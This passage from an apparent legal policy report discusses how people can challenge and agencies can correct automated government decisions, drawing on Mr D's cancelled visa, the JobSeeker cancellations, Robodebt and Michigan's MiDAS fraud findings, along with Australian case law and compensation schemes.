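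As with the aged care reviews, the share of challenges that succeed does not show how often a program is wrong. In Idaho, 62 per cent of reconsidered budgets rose, although staff thought that far fewer budgets overall were inadequate. The same caution applies to Wallace's claim that the tribunal overturns the agency's decision in about 80 per cent of the disability insurance matters that reach it. Landau and colleagues suggest treating a high rate of challenges as a possible sign of flaws in the system, which seems the right use for such figures.

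### Payments and deadlines

An agency that wants to stop an existing payment can keep paying until the internal review is over. At the lowest ordinary JobSeeker rate, paying through a six-week review would cost about $2,145. If the person loses, the agency may have to recover that money or write it off. If the agency stops the payment and turns out to be wrong, the person may have been evicted by the time the back payment arrives. This is essentially the reasoning in *Goldberg*, and it justifies continuing payments that people live on.

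Continuing payments during a review gives people a reason to seek one even when they expect to lose. The agency can limit what it pays in these cases by deciding them first. A new grant is harder because there is no payment to continue, so the father has to rely on a fast check.

The law should also establish when a corrected decision takes effect. The Attorney-General's Department found that most automated decision provisions do not cover this, so someone who wins a review could still have to argue over whether the correction applies to earlier months. If a review reveals that a program paid someone too much, the reviewer should let the person respond before replacing the decision. Some laws require an agency to waive a debt caused by its own error if the person received the money in good faith and repayment would cause severe financial hardship.

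Time limits let agencies close files and make decisions while the evidence is fresh. Idaho allowed 28 days to appeal a decision on services, and 28 days is also a standard period for applying to Australia's tribunal. The period should start when the person receives reasons, because until then they can't tell whether they have grounds to object. Agencies also need the power to accept late requests, because the job seekers whose payments the system unlawfully cancelled couldn't have discovered the fault within 28 days.

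### Whether later review can make up for an automated decision

An agency might argue that a program can safely make the first decision as long as a person will reconsider it on request. This would be quick and consistent, and it would let officials concentrate on disputed cases, in which the applicant's objection often shows them the mistake. A tribunal's decision also replaces the agency's, so a fair hearing can remedy an unfair first decision for applicants who get a hearing.

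Human review works well for decisions under fixed rules. If the program rejects a driving instructor's application because it has confused her with somebody whose driver licence is suspended, a phone call and a corrected record should solve the problem. The mistake delays her by a few days, but correcting it requires no discretion.

Review by a human works much less well if the applicant is poor or ill. Landau and colleagues note that many people cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and an appeal can mean confusing forms and time away from work or caregiving. Harm may also occur before anyone looks at the case. The Attorney-General's Department acknowledges that Robodebt did considerable damage before merits review and judicial review could stop it.

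Another objection to relying on later review is that everyone who applies for the discretionary hardship grant is entitled to have an official consider whether to pay it, but only the few who ask for review get this. For everyone else, the program's refusal is final. That is much the same as the agency deciding in advance to refuse every application of that type, which *Kynoch* does not allow. Unless Parliament has clearly authorised a program to exercise the discretion, the option of review should not make those refusals lawful.

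Requests for review may not stay rare, because a chatbot can now write a plausible objection in seconds. If half of the wrongly refused applicants asked for a review, far fewer mistakes would go uncorrected, but the agency would need many more reviewers. An agency that can provide review only because few people request it should plan for an increase.

### The 2026 review bill

The Australian government introduced the Administrative and Judicial Review Legislation Amendment Bill 2026 on 1 July (Australian Government Solicitor, 2026), mainly to reduce the tribunal's backlog. The House of Representatives was debating it on 18 August. A law that Parliament passed in February already lets the tribunal decide more cases without an oral hearing, according to Hall & Wilcox's *No hearing?* (2026).

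None of the measures that supporters and critics have emphasised treats automated decisions differently from human ones. They do not create a right to a human reviewer or remove a right of review because a program made the decision. But they would affect people who challenge a program's decision:

| Measure | Possible effect on someone challenging an automated decision |
|---|---|
| Registrars could dismiss applications with no reasonable prospects of success | An applicant who does not know what the program did may seem to have no case |
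| The tribunal could give its reasons orally in migration cases, and in writing only on request | Less time to find a legal error before going to court |
| Some migration applicants would have to verify their identity | Dismissal if they do not comply |
| The tribunal would lose its capacity to reconsider its own decisions | Some of its mistakes could be harder to correct |

Wallace supports the change for registrars because it would leave tribunal members more time for substantive cases. More than nine in ten of the tribunal's 112 registrars have qualifications in law, dispute resolution or both. The Law Council of Australia objects that judging an application's prospects is a job for tribunal members. The council wants applicants to have at least a right to be heard before a registrar dismisses their case (Taylor, 2026, *Law Council of Australia notes equity issues in ART reform bill*).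 That right would be especially valuable after an automated refusal, because the applicant could use it to ask for the program's records.

The time limits in migration cases are also tight. The Asylum Seeker Resource Centre, which gives legal help to refugees, explains them in its *Submission to Senate Legal and Constitutional Affairs Committee* (2026). An applicant has 35 days from the oral decision to go to court. If she asks for written reasons on day 14, the last day allowed, and the tribunal takes its full 14 days, she receives them on day 28. She then has a week to find a lawyer and identify a legal error, or less if regulations give the tribunal longer. The department, by contrast, could request written reasons at any time.

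Written reasons would remain compulsory in social security, veterans' entitlements, aged care and disability insurance cases, so this change would not affect most of the Australian benefit programs that have caused trouble. Kate Chaney describes her bill on automated decisions as providing "a fast, genuine right to review". The bill addresses automation more directly than the government's, but agencies would still need enough reviewers to review decisions quickly.

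## Correcting one wrong decision and thousands

A right of review achieves little if the officials handling an objection will not check what the program did. In October 2023 an automated process at Australia's Department of Home Affairs unlawfully cancelled a man's visa. The department took more than two months to fix this, even though his lawyer had sent it the document proving the mistake. To correct a single decision, an agency needs an official who will look at it and the legal power to change it. If a program has repeated the mistake thousands of times, the agency must also find the people affected and work out what it owes them.

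### Mr D's visa

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025) calls the man Mr D. He lived in Australia with his wife and two children and had applied for a protection visa, which Australia grants to refugees. He held a bridging visa while he waited. The department refused the protection visa, and he applied to the federal review tribunal. One division took his case and another took his wife's. He asked for a single hearing, but the tribunal declined.

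The first division set aside the refusal of Mr D's application and sent it back to the department. Three months later the second division sent his wife's application back too, and said it had no jurisdiction over Mr D's because the first division had already dealt with it. The department recorded that the second division had no jurisdiction but left out the reason. An automated process then cancelled Mr D's bridging visa under a rule for people who have not validly applied for review.

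His employer suspended him, and the family lost its only income. At each of these points, a simple check would have prevented the problem or ended it:

| Point | What the department did | Check that would have ended it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording the ruling | Left out why the second division had no jurisdiction | Compare the entry with the first ruling, already in its records |
| Cancelling the visa | Let the system act on the entry | Have an official read both rulings first |
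| The lawyer's request for a new visa | Told Mr D to apply again | Read the ruling that the lawyer had sent |
| His first new application | Refused it because he supposedly had no protection application pending | Look up the protection application |
| His second new application | Refused it because the cancellation still stood | Ask whether the cancellation was lawful |
| His complaints | Replied that a decision, once made, "cannot be reviewed" | Pass them to someone who could revoke the cancellation |

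The program made only one of these mistakes, by applying a rule to an incomplete record. The department then had four chances to correct it. By Mr D's second new application, the department was treating the cancellation as a fact about him that justified refusing him again. The Commonwealth Ombudsman called that refusal factually correct but unreasonable.

The department granted his third application and told him it trusted that this resolved the matter. It did not apologise or mention compensation. When the Ombudsman asked about compensation, the department replied that Mr D had not applied for any and that its website had information about the scheme. It has since agreed to apologise, tell him how to claim, and review the delay and how it records tribunal rulings.

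An agency cannot investigate its software every time someone dislikes a result, and the Ombudsman asks it to check an output only when there is "a serious question about it". A tribunal ruling that contradicts the system's record clearly raises such a question, and reading the ruling would have taken a few minutes.

### When an official may reopen a decision

The department's reply to Mr D resembles the legal doctrine of *functus officio*, under which someone who has made a final decision no longer has the power to remake it. The doctrine lets people rely on what an agency has told them. Without it, the licensing office could grant an instructor's licence in March and reverse that decision in April.

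The doctrine is weaker for officials than for courts. Under section 33(1) of Australia's Acts Interpretation Act 1901, an official may exercise a statutory power "from time to time as occasion requires", unless the Act creating the power shows a contrary intention. The law firm Clayton Utz observes in *What people think Bhardwaj means* that decision-makers increasingly rely on this section to remake decisions, because it does not require them to show first that the original was legally invalid.

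If the decision was invalid, there may be a further argument for correcting it. In the High Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration and Multicultural Affairs v Bhardwaj* (2002), a student had asked a tribunal to review the cancellation of his visa. The evening before the hearing, his agent faxed to say he was ill and ask for another date. Nobody showed the fax to the tribunal member, who confirmed the cancellation because the student had offered no explanation. When the agent pointed out the fax, the tribunal held a new hearing, accepted the student's explanation and restored the visa.

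The minister then went to court to undo the correction, arguing that the tribunal had used up its power with the first decision, and lost. Justices Gaudron and Gummow reasoned that a decision affected by jurisdictional error, one that takes it outside the decision-maker's legal power, is in law "no decision at all", so the tribunal still had a duty to decide. Chief Justice Gleeson agreed with the result on narrower grounds. He thought finality a powerful consideration and looked to the particular statute, but the tribunal had meant to give the student a hearing and had failed because of an office slip.

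The broader reasoning fits cases where a program skips a discretionary decision. If the Act requires an official to consider whether to cancel a payment and nobody does, the duty to consider it remains. On this view, an agency that discovers the fault does not have to wait for each person to sue before correcting it.

But later courts have limited *Bhardwaj*. Clayton Utz cites *Jadwan* (2003), which held that the consequences of an invalid decision depend on the statute. In *Stambe v Minister for Health (No 2)* (2019), a minister had unlawfully approved a pharmacy, which then received government benefits. If the approval had never existed, the pharmacy would have had to repay them. The Federal Court of Australia held that the Act kept the approval in effect until a court set it aside. A flawed decision can also remain in effect against the person it concerns. In *SZKUO v Minister for Immigration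 and Citizenship* (2009), in the same court, a visa applicant argued that an application was not "finally determined" because the tribunal's decision was legally flawed. A court had already exercised its discretion not to set that decision aside, and the applicant lost the appeal.

An official should therefore be more willing to reopen a refusal than an approval. If the licensing office refused an applicant after overlooking her reference, it can probably decide again, and nobody is likely to object if she gets her licence. If the office instead licensed her by mistake and she has since bought a car with dual controls, it should look for an express power to revoke the licence, and hear from her before using that power.

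### Powers to substitute a better decision

Parliament can avoid much of this uncertainty by giving officials an express power to replace a program's decision. Some of these powers, such as section 495B of the Migration Act, allow only a decision more favourable to the person affected. A comparable power over tribunal decisions, reproduced on the legal database AustLII, has the same limit. The minister must use it personally and report each use to Parliament.

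The restriction protects people who have relied on a favourable decision. If a program grants a visa and its holder moves to Australia, the department cannot take the visa away just because the software was faulty. It has to use its ordinary cancellation powers and provide any notice and hearing they require. A correction that only helps someone needs fewer safeguards, so an official can make it on the day she finds the mistake.

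The drawback is that some people keep things they should not have. An instructor who never passed the course could be dangerous, so a licensing Act needs a way to correct that mistake too. It can also be hard to tell whether a decision is "more favourable", for instance if the new visa lasts longer but does not allow its holder to work.

Section 495B's other condition, that the program malfunctioned, is a bigger problem. The program that cancelled Mr D's visa seems to have worked as designed on a faulty record, so a power like this might not have helped him. A wider power, like the substitution clause suggested for the licensing Act, would have helped him.

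### Seven steps for a repeated error

Suppose the licensing office's program restarts the three-year count whenever an applicant's own driver licence lapses, even for a week. Lawyers advise that the Act does not allow this. The program has refused hundreds of people, and most of them believed it. The office should take these steps, starting each one as soon as it can:

1. **Stop the program.** Pause automatic refusals on this ground as soon as there is a serious doubt. The rest of the system can keep running.
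2. **Find everyone affected.** Search the records for every refusal that used the faulty rule, including those nobody complained about. Some people may never have applied because the website told them they were ineligible.
3. **Correct the decisions without waiting for complaints.** Reopen each application. An official will still have to decide whether the person is fit and proper, because the program refused them before anyone considered it.
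4. **Repay.** Return any money that the office took or withheld because of the error, such as the fee for a second application.
5. **Compensate.** Make good other losses, such as a job offer that an applicant lost.
6. **Explain.** Tell each person which decision was wrong, when the office made it, why it was wrong and what happens next. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *How to deliver an effective apology* advises that an apology has more effect if it comes promptly and with practical action.
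7. **Fix the cause.** Correct the rule, test it against the Act, and find out why nobody noticed.

Repairing a system can create new errors. DEWR's repairs to two early faults in the job-seeker system caused a third, which left some people in the Penalty Zone after the department had removed a demerit. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, this third fault led to 99 wrongly imposed penalties on 73 people.

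### Repaying the job seekers

The same department had to remedy the cancellations made without anyone exercising the discretion that Parliament introduced in 2022. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) counts 985 such decisions affecting 964 people. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of this group, compared with about 16 per cent of people using the employment service over a similar period. Nearly a quarter of the group had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness, homelessness or poor literacy.

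DEWR paused the program in July 2024 but did not announce the pause until February 2025, and it began writing to the people affected on 5 June 2025. In a letter dated 7 February 2025, Services Australia still warned of cancellation after another failure.

The department could not simply restore the payments because, according to DEWR's *Standard Operating Procedures*, limits on back payments left no practical remedy under social security law. The department instead used the Scheme for Compensation for Detriment caused by Defective Administration, which lets federal agencies pay people harmed by poor administration when the law does not require payment. Services Australia distinguishes these payments from legal liability, where an agency must settle a claim if it would probably lose in court.

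The scheme requires an individual assessment, so reviewing officers had to work out, sometimes three years later, how an official would have used a discretion that nobody had exercised. They first accepted that the administration had been defective. Then they searched each person's records and asked whether an official who had properly considered the case would probably have left the payment in place. They could use information the original official never had.

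If the answer was yes, officers recommended paying at least the four weeks' income the person had lost. If the answer was no, a second officer checked the file, and the department invited the person to send more information. A team leader tried to settle any disagreement between officers.

The procedures list many circumstances, including unsafe housing, illness, domestic violence, caring duties and paid work. Officers also had to consider whether the person could have understood the requirements or reached the appointment in a reasonable time. But the main list comes from the legal instrument on reasonable excuses, so an officer working through it could easily decide again whether the job seeker had an excuse, which officials had already considered. The procedures do say that a payment might deserve to continue without an excuse, but they offer less guidance on the question the new discretion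 raised, which was whether losing four weeks' income was a sensible response to the failure.

By 1 December 2025 DEWR had recommended compensation for 651 people, worth $936,124.80. It had paid 604 of them $872,963.80, an average of about $1,445 each. Of the 313 people it had not recommended for compensation, only 54 had sent more information for a second review.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman concluded that this approach was not fair or reasonable. In the first letter, the department did not tell people when or why their payment had been cancelled, although the letter might prompt them to look for evidence from 2022. The outcome letter did not give the amount. Anyone who had borrowed money or paid late fees because of the cancellation had to make a separate claim. The Ombudsman thought the department should have asked at the start about all losses, including stress and trauma.

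DEWR did more than many agencies do by reviewing every file without waiting for a claim, and it could compensate people who had sent it nothing. But a person whose file recorded an illness had a much better chance of payment than someone who had been just as ill and had never told the employment services provider.

DEWR accepted the recommendations and has since opened a larger compensation process for other cancellations under the same framework. *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* covers people who lost payments between April 2022 and December 2025 for refusing or leaving work, if the decision-maker may not have used discretion properly. It also covers people whom the system generally cut off too early, from December 2020, for not reconnecting with employment services. The 964 may be a small part of the total. The Ombudsman's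 December report cites a September 2025 *Guardian* analysis that put the number of people with illegally cancelled payments above 300,000.

The new process addresses several of the Ombudsman's criticisms. Under DEWR's *Principles of compensation*, letters will identify the cancellation and its date, and people can claim all their losses at once. A written statement will usually be enough to claim the lost income. Other losses of up to $250 in total also need little evidence, while larger ones need documents. The department aims to decide within 90 days.

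The scheme is a step backwards in one respect, because people now have to apply. DEWR began sending invitations in October 2026 to those it considers most likely to qualify, but someone who has moved house or distrusts the department may not respond. The scheme also excludes stress, humiliation and grief unless they relate to a personal injury, so it falls short of what the Ombudsman wanted for the first group.

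The cause is only partly fixed. Cancellations for failing to reconnect and suspensions for refusing work resumed on 26 October 2026. Simon Duggan, the department's secretary, says in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* that cancellations under section 42AF(2) will stay paused until safeguards are in place. He expects these cancellations to resume in the first quarter of 2027, with the human involvement that the government has promised.

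### Robodebt and the rulings that changed nothing

Robodebt began in 2015 as a way to find people who had been overpaid welfare. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office usually held only an annual figure. The program spread that figure evenly across the year and compared the result with what people had reported.

Suppose someone earned $26,000 in a year by working for 13 fortnights at $2,000 each. She was unemployed for the other 13, correctly reported no income and received a benefit. Averaging her income over the year gives $1,000 a fortnight, so she seems to have hidden $13,000 of earnings while on benefits. The agency asked people like her to explain the difference. If they could not find payslips from several years earlier, it could demand repayment based on the average.

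From early 2017, members of the federal tribunal, including the law professor Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The agency did not seek an authoritative ruling by appealing. It complied in the individual cases but kept using averaging on everyone else. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn that somebody had won.

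Mr D's department failed to apply a tribunal ruling to Mr D, the only person it concerned. The agency behind Robodebt applied the rulings against it only to the people who had brought the cases. When an agency loses a case on a point built into its software, it should treat the ruling as evidence about every case the software has decided.

The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case brought by Deanna Amato. It announced refunds in May 2020. When the Federal Court approved a class action settlement in June 2021, Justice Bernard Murphy found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least $1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them. The settlement added $112 million in compensation, mainly for the time people had gone without the money.

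A royal commission then uncovered much more about what officials had known, and lawyers for the group sought to reopen the settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another $475 million. Refunds could not make up for years of worry or calls from debt collectors. The royal commission's report, in a passage the Commonwealth Ombudsman quotes, called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, although a human would have helped only if she had been free to reject the averaging.

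### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The program looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records and could decide by itself that someone had committed fraud. It sometimes spread earnings across a whole quarter, much as Robodebt spread them across a year. The agency often sent its questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and the program could treat a failure to reply as a sign of fraud. The penalty was up to four times the disputed benefits, and the state could take it from wages and tax refunds.

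The agency stopped fully automated fraud findings in 2015 and began to review old ones. An early review of 22,427 cases found that 93 per cent did not involve fraud. The completed review in 2017 covered more cases:

| How the agency had found fraud | Cases | Findings that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the program alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate than fully automated ones, although the two groups may have contained different kinds of case. Officials still took part in nearly 10,000 wrong findings of fraud. Reopening only the fully automated cases would have left those findings in place.

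The state refunded about US$21 million. People who had lost money also sued over the lack of a fair process, in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency*. The state resisted for years, partly by arguing that the plaintiffs had no right to damages. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court held that they could seek damages for a breach of the state constitution, and the state agreed to a US$20 million settlement that October.

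The three programs compare as follows:

| | Job-seeker cancellations, section 42AF(2) | Robodebt | MiDAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error began | April 2022 | 2015 | October 2013 |
| Program stopped | July 2024 | November 2019 | 2015 |
| Time in use | 27 months | More than 4 years | About 2 years |
| First steps to put it right | Letters from June 2025 | Refunds announced in May 2020 | Review finished in 2017 |
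| People or cases affected | 964 people | About 433,000 people | About 44,000 wrong findings |
| Money returned | $872,963.80 by December 2025 | About $751 million | About US$21 million |
| Further compensation | By separate claim | $112 million, then $475 million | US$20 million |

The job-seeker error involved by far the fewest cases, yet DEWR took eleven months after stopping the cancellations to start writing to people. It spent much of that time obtaining legal advice and designing a process to reconsider each decision.

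### Correcting in bulk or case by case

Robodebt was the easiest of the three to correct in bulk. Averaging alone could never prove a debt, so the government could refund everyone without first checking what each person had earned. Some had probably been overpaid, but the government had no lawful proof. Michigan could likewise have started by cancelling every automated fraud finding and reopening only those with real evidence. Because 85 per cent of the findings were wrong, this would have helped most people much sooner.

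The job-seeker cancellations are harder to correct, because a proper decision could lawfully have gone either way. DEWR therefore compensated only those who would probably have kept their payments. This avoids compensating people for losses that would have happened anyway, and it seems fair to those whose payments were lawfully cancelled under the old law.

But the test of probability works badly for discretionary decisions. DEWR tells reviewing officers that different people may reasonably reach different conclusions from the same information. Imagine 100 job seekers in similar positions, each with a 40 per cent chance that an official would have let them keep their payments. About 40 would have kept them, but the test compensates nobody, because cancellation was the more probable result in each case. If the chance were 60 per cent, the test would compensate all 100. The department could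 have paid each person a share of their lost income equal to that chance, but no officer can calculate the chance from an old computer record.

The test is also probably harder for job seekers to meet than a court's would be. According to Clayton Utz, a court deciding whether an error matters asks if the result could realistically have been different. A 40 per cent chance would easily satisfy that. On the reasoning of Justices Gaudron and Gummow, a cancellation made without the required discretion may have had no legal effect, and if so, it hardly matters what an official would have done. A court might reach a different answer under the social security Act, as happened under the health Act in *Stambe*. Still, the Ombudsman had good reason to say that an unlawful cancellation remained unlawful even if a lawful one had been possible.

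Delay makes the exercise less reliable. Providers may have kept poor notes, and the job seeker may not remember why she missed an appointment in 2022. The reviewing officer knows what happened afterwards and works for the department that made the mistake. The officer can carefully estimate what someone else would have decided, but cannot give the job seeker the hearing she did not get.

Compensating people for all 985 cancellations, at the average of about $1,445, would have cost only roughly $1.42 million, less than half a million dollars more than DEWR had recommended by December 2025. Savings on reviews, second checks and letters would have offset part of that difference. In its first report, the Commonwealth Ombudsman had told the agencies to consider large-scale remedies as well as individual ones. The existing compensation scheme was an obstacle because it requires individual assessment,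 but the government could have asked Parliament for a different one.

A standard payment of four weeks' income is too little for someone who was evicted, and a larger flat sum would overpay most of the others. The agency should automatically pay everyone for the basic loss and let people claim for any further loss, with an official to help them. DEWR did much the same for the people it compensated, but a third of the group never received the first payment.

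Bulk correction is much less suitable when the error was in people's favour. If the licensing office finds that its program licensed 300 instructors who had never passed the course, it should stop issuing such licences at once, but it should not use another program to cancel all 300 overnight. Some may have passed an equivalent course elsewhere, and the office's records may be wrong about others. Each instructor needs notice and a chance to answer before an official decides, or the correction could repeat what happened to Mr D.
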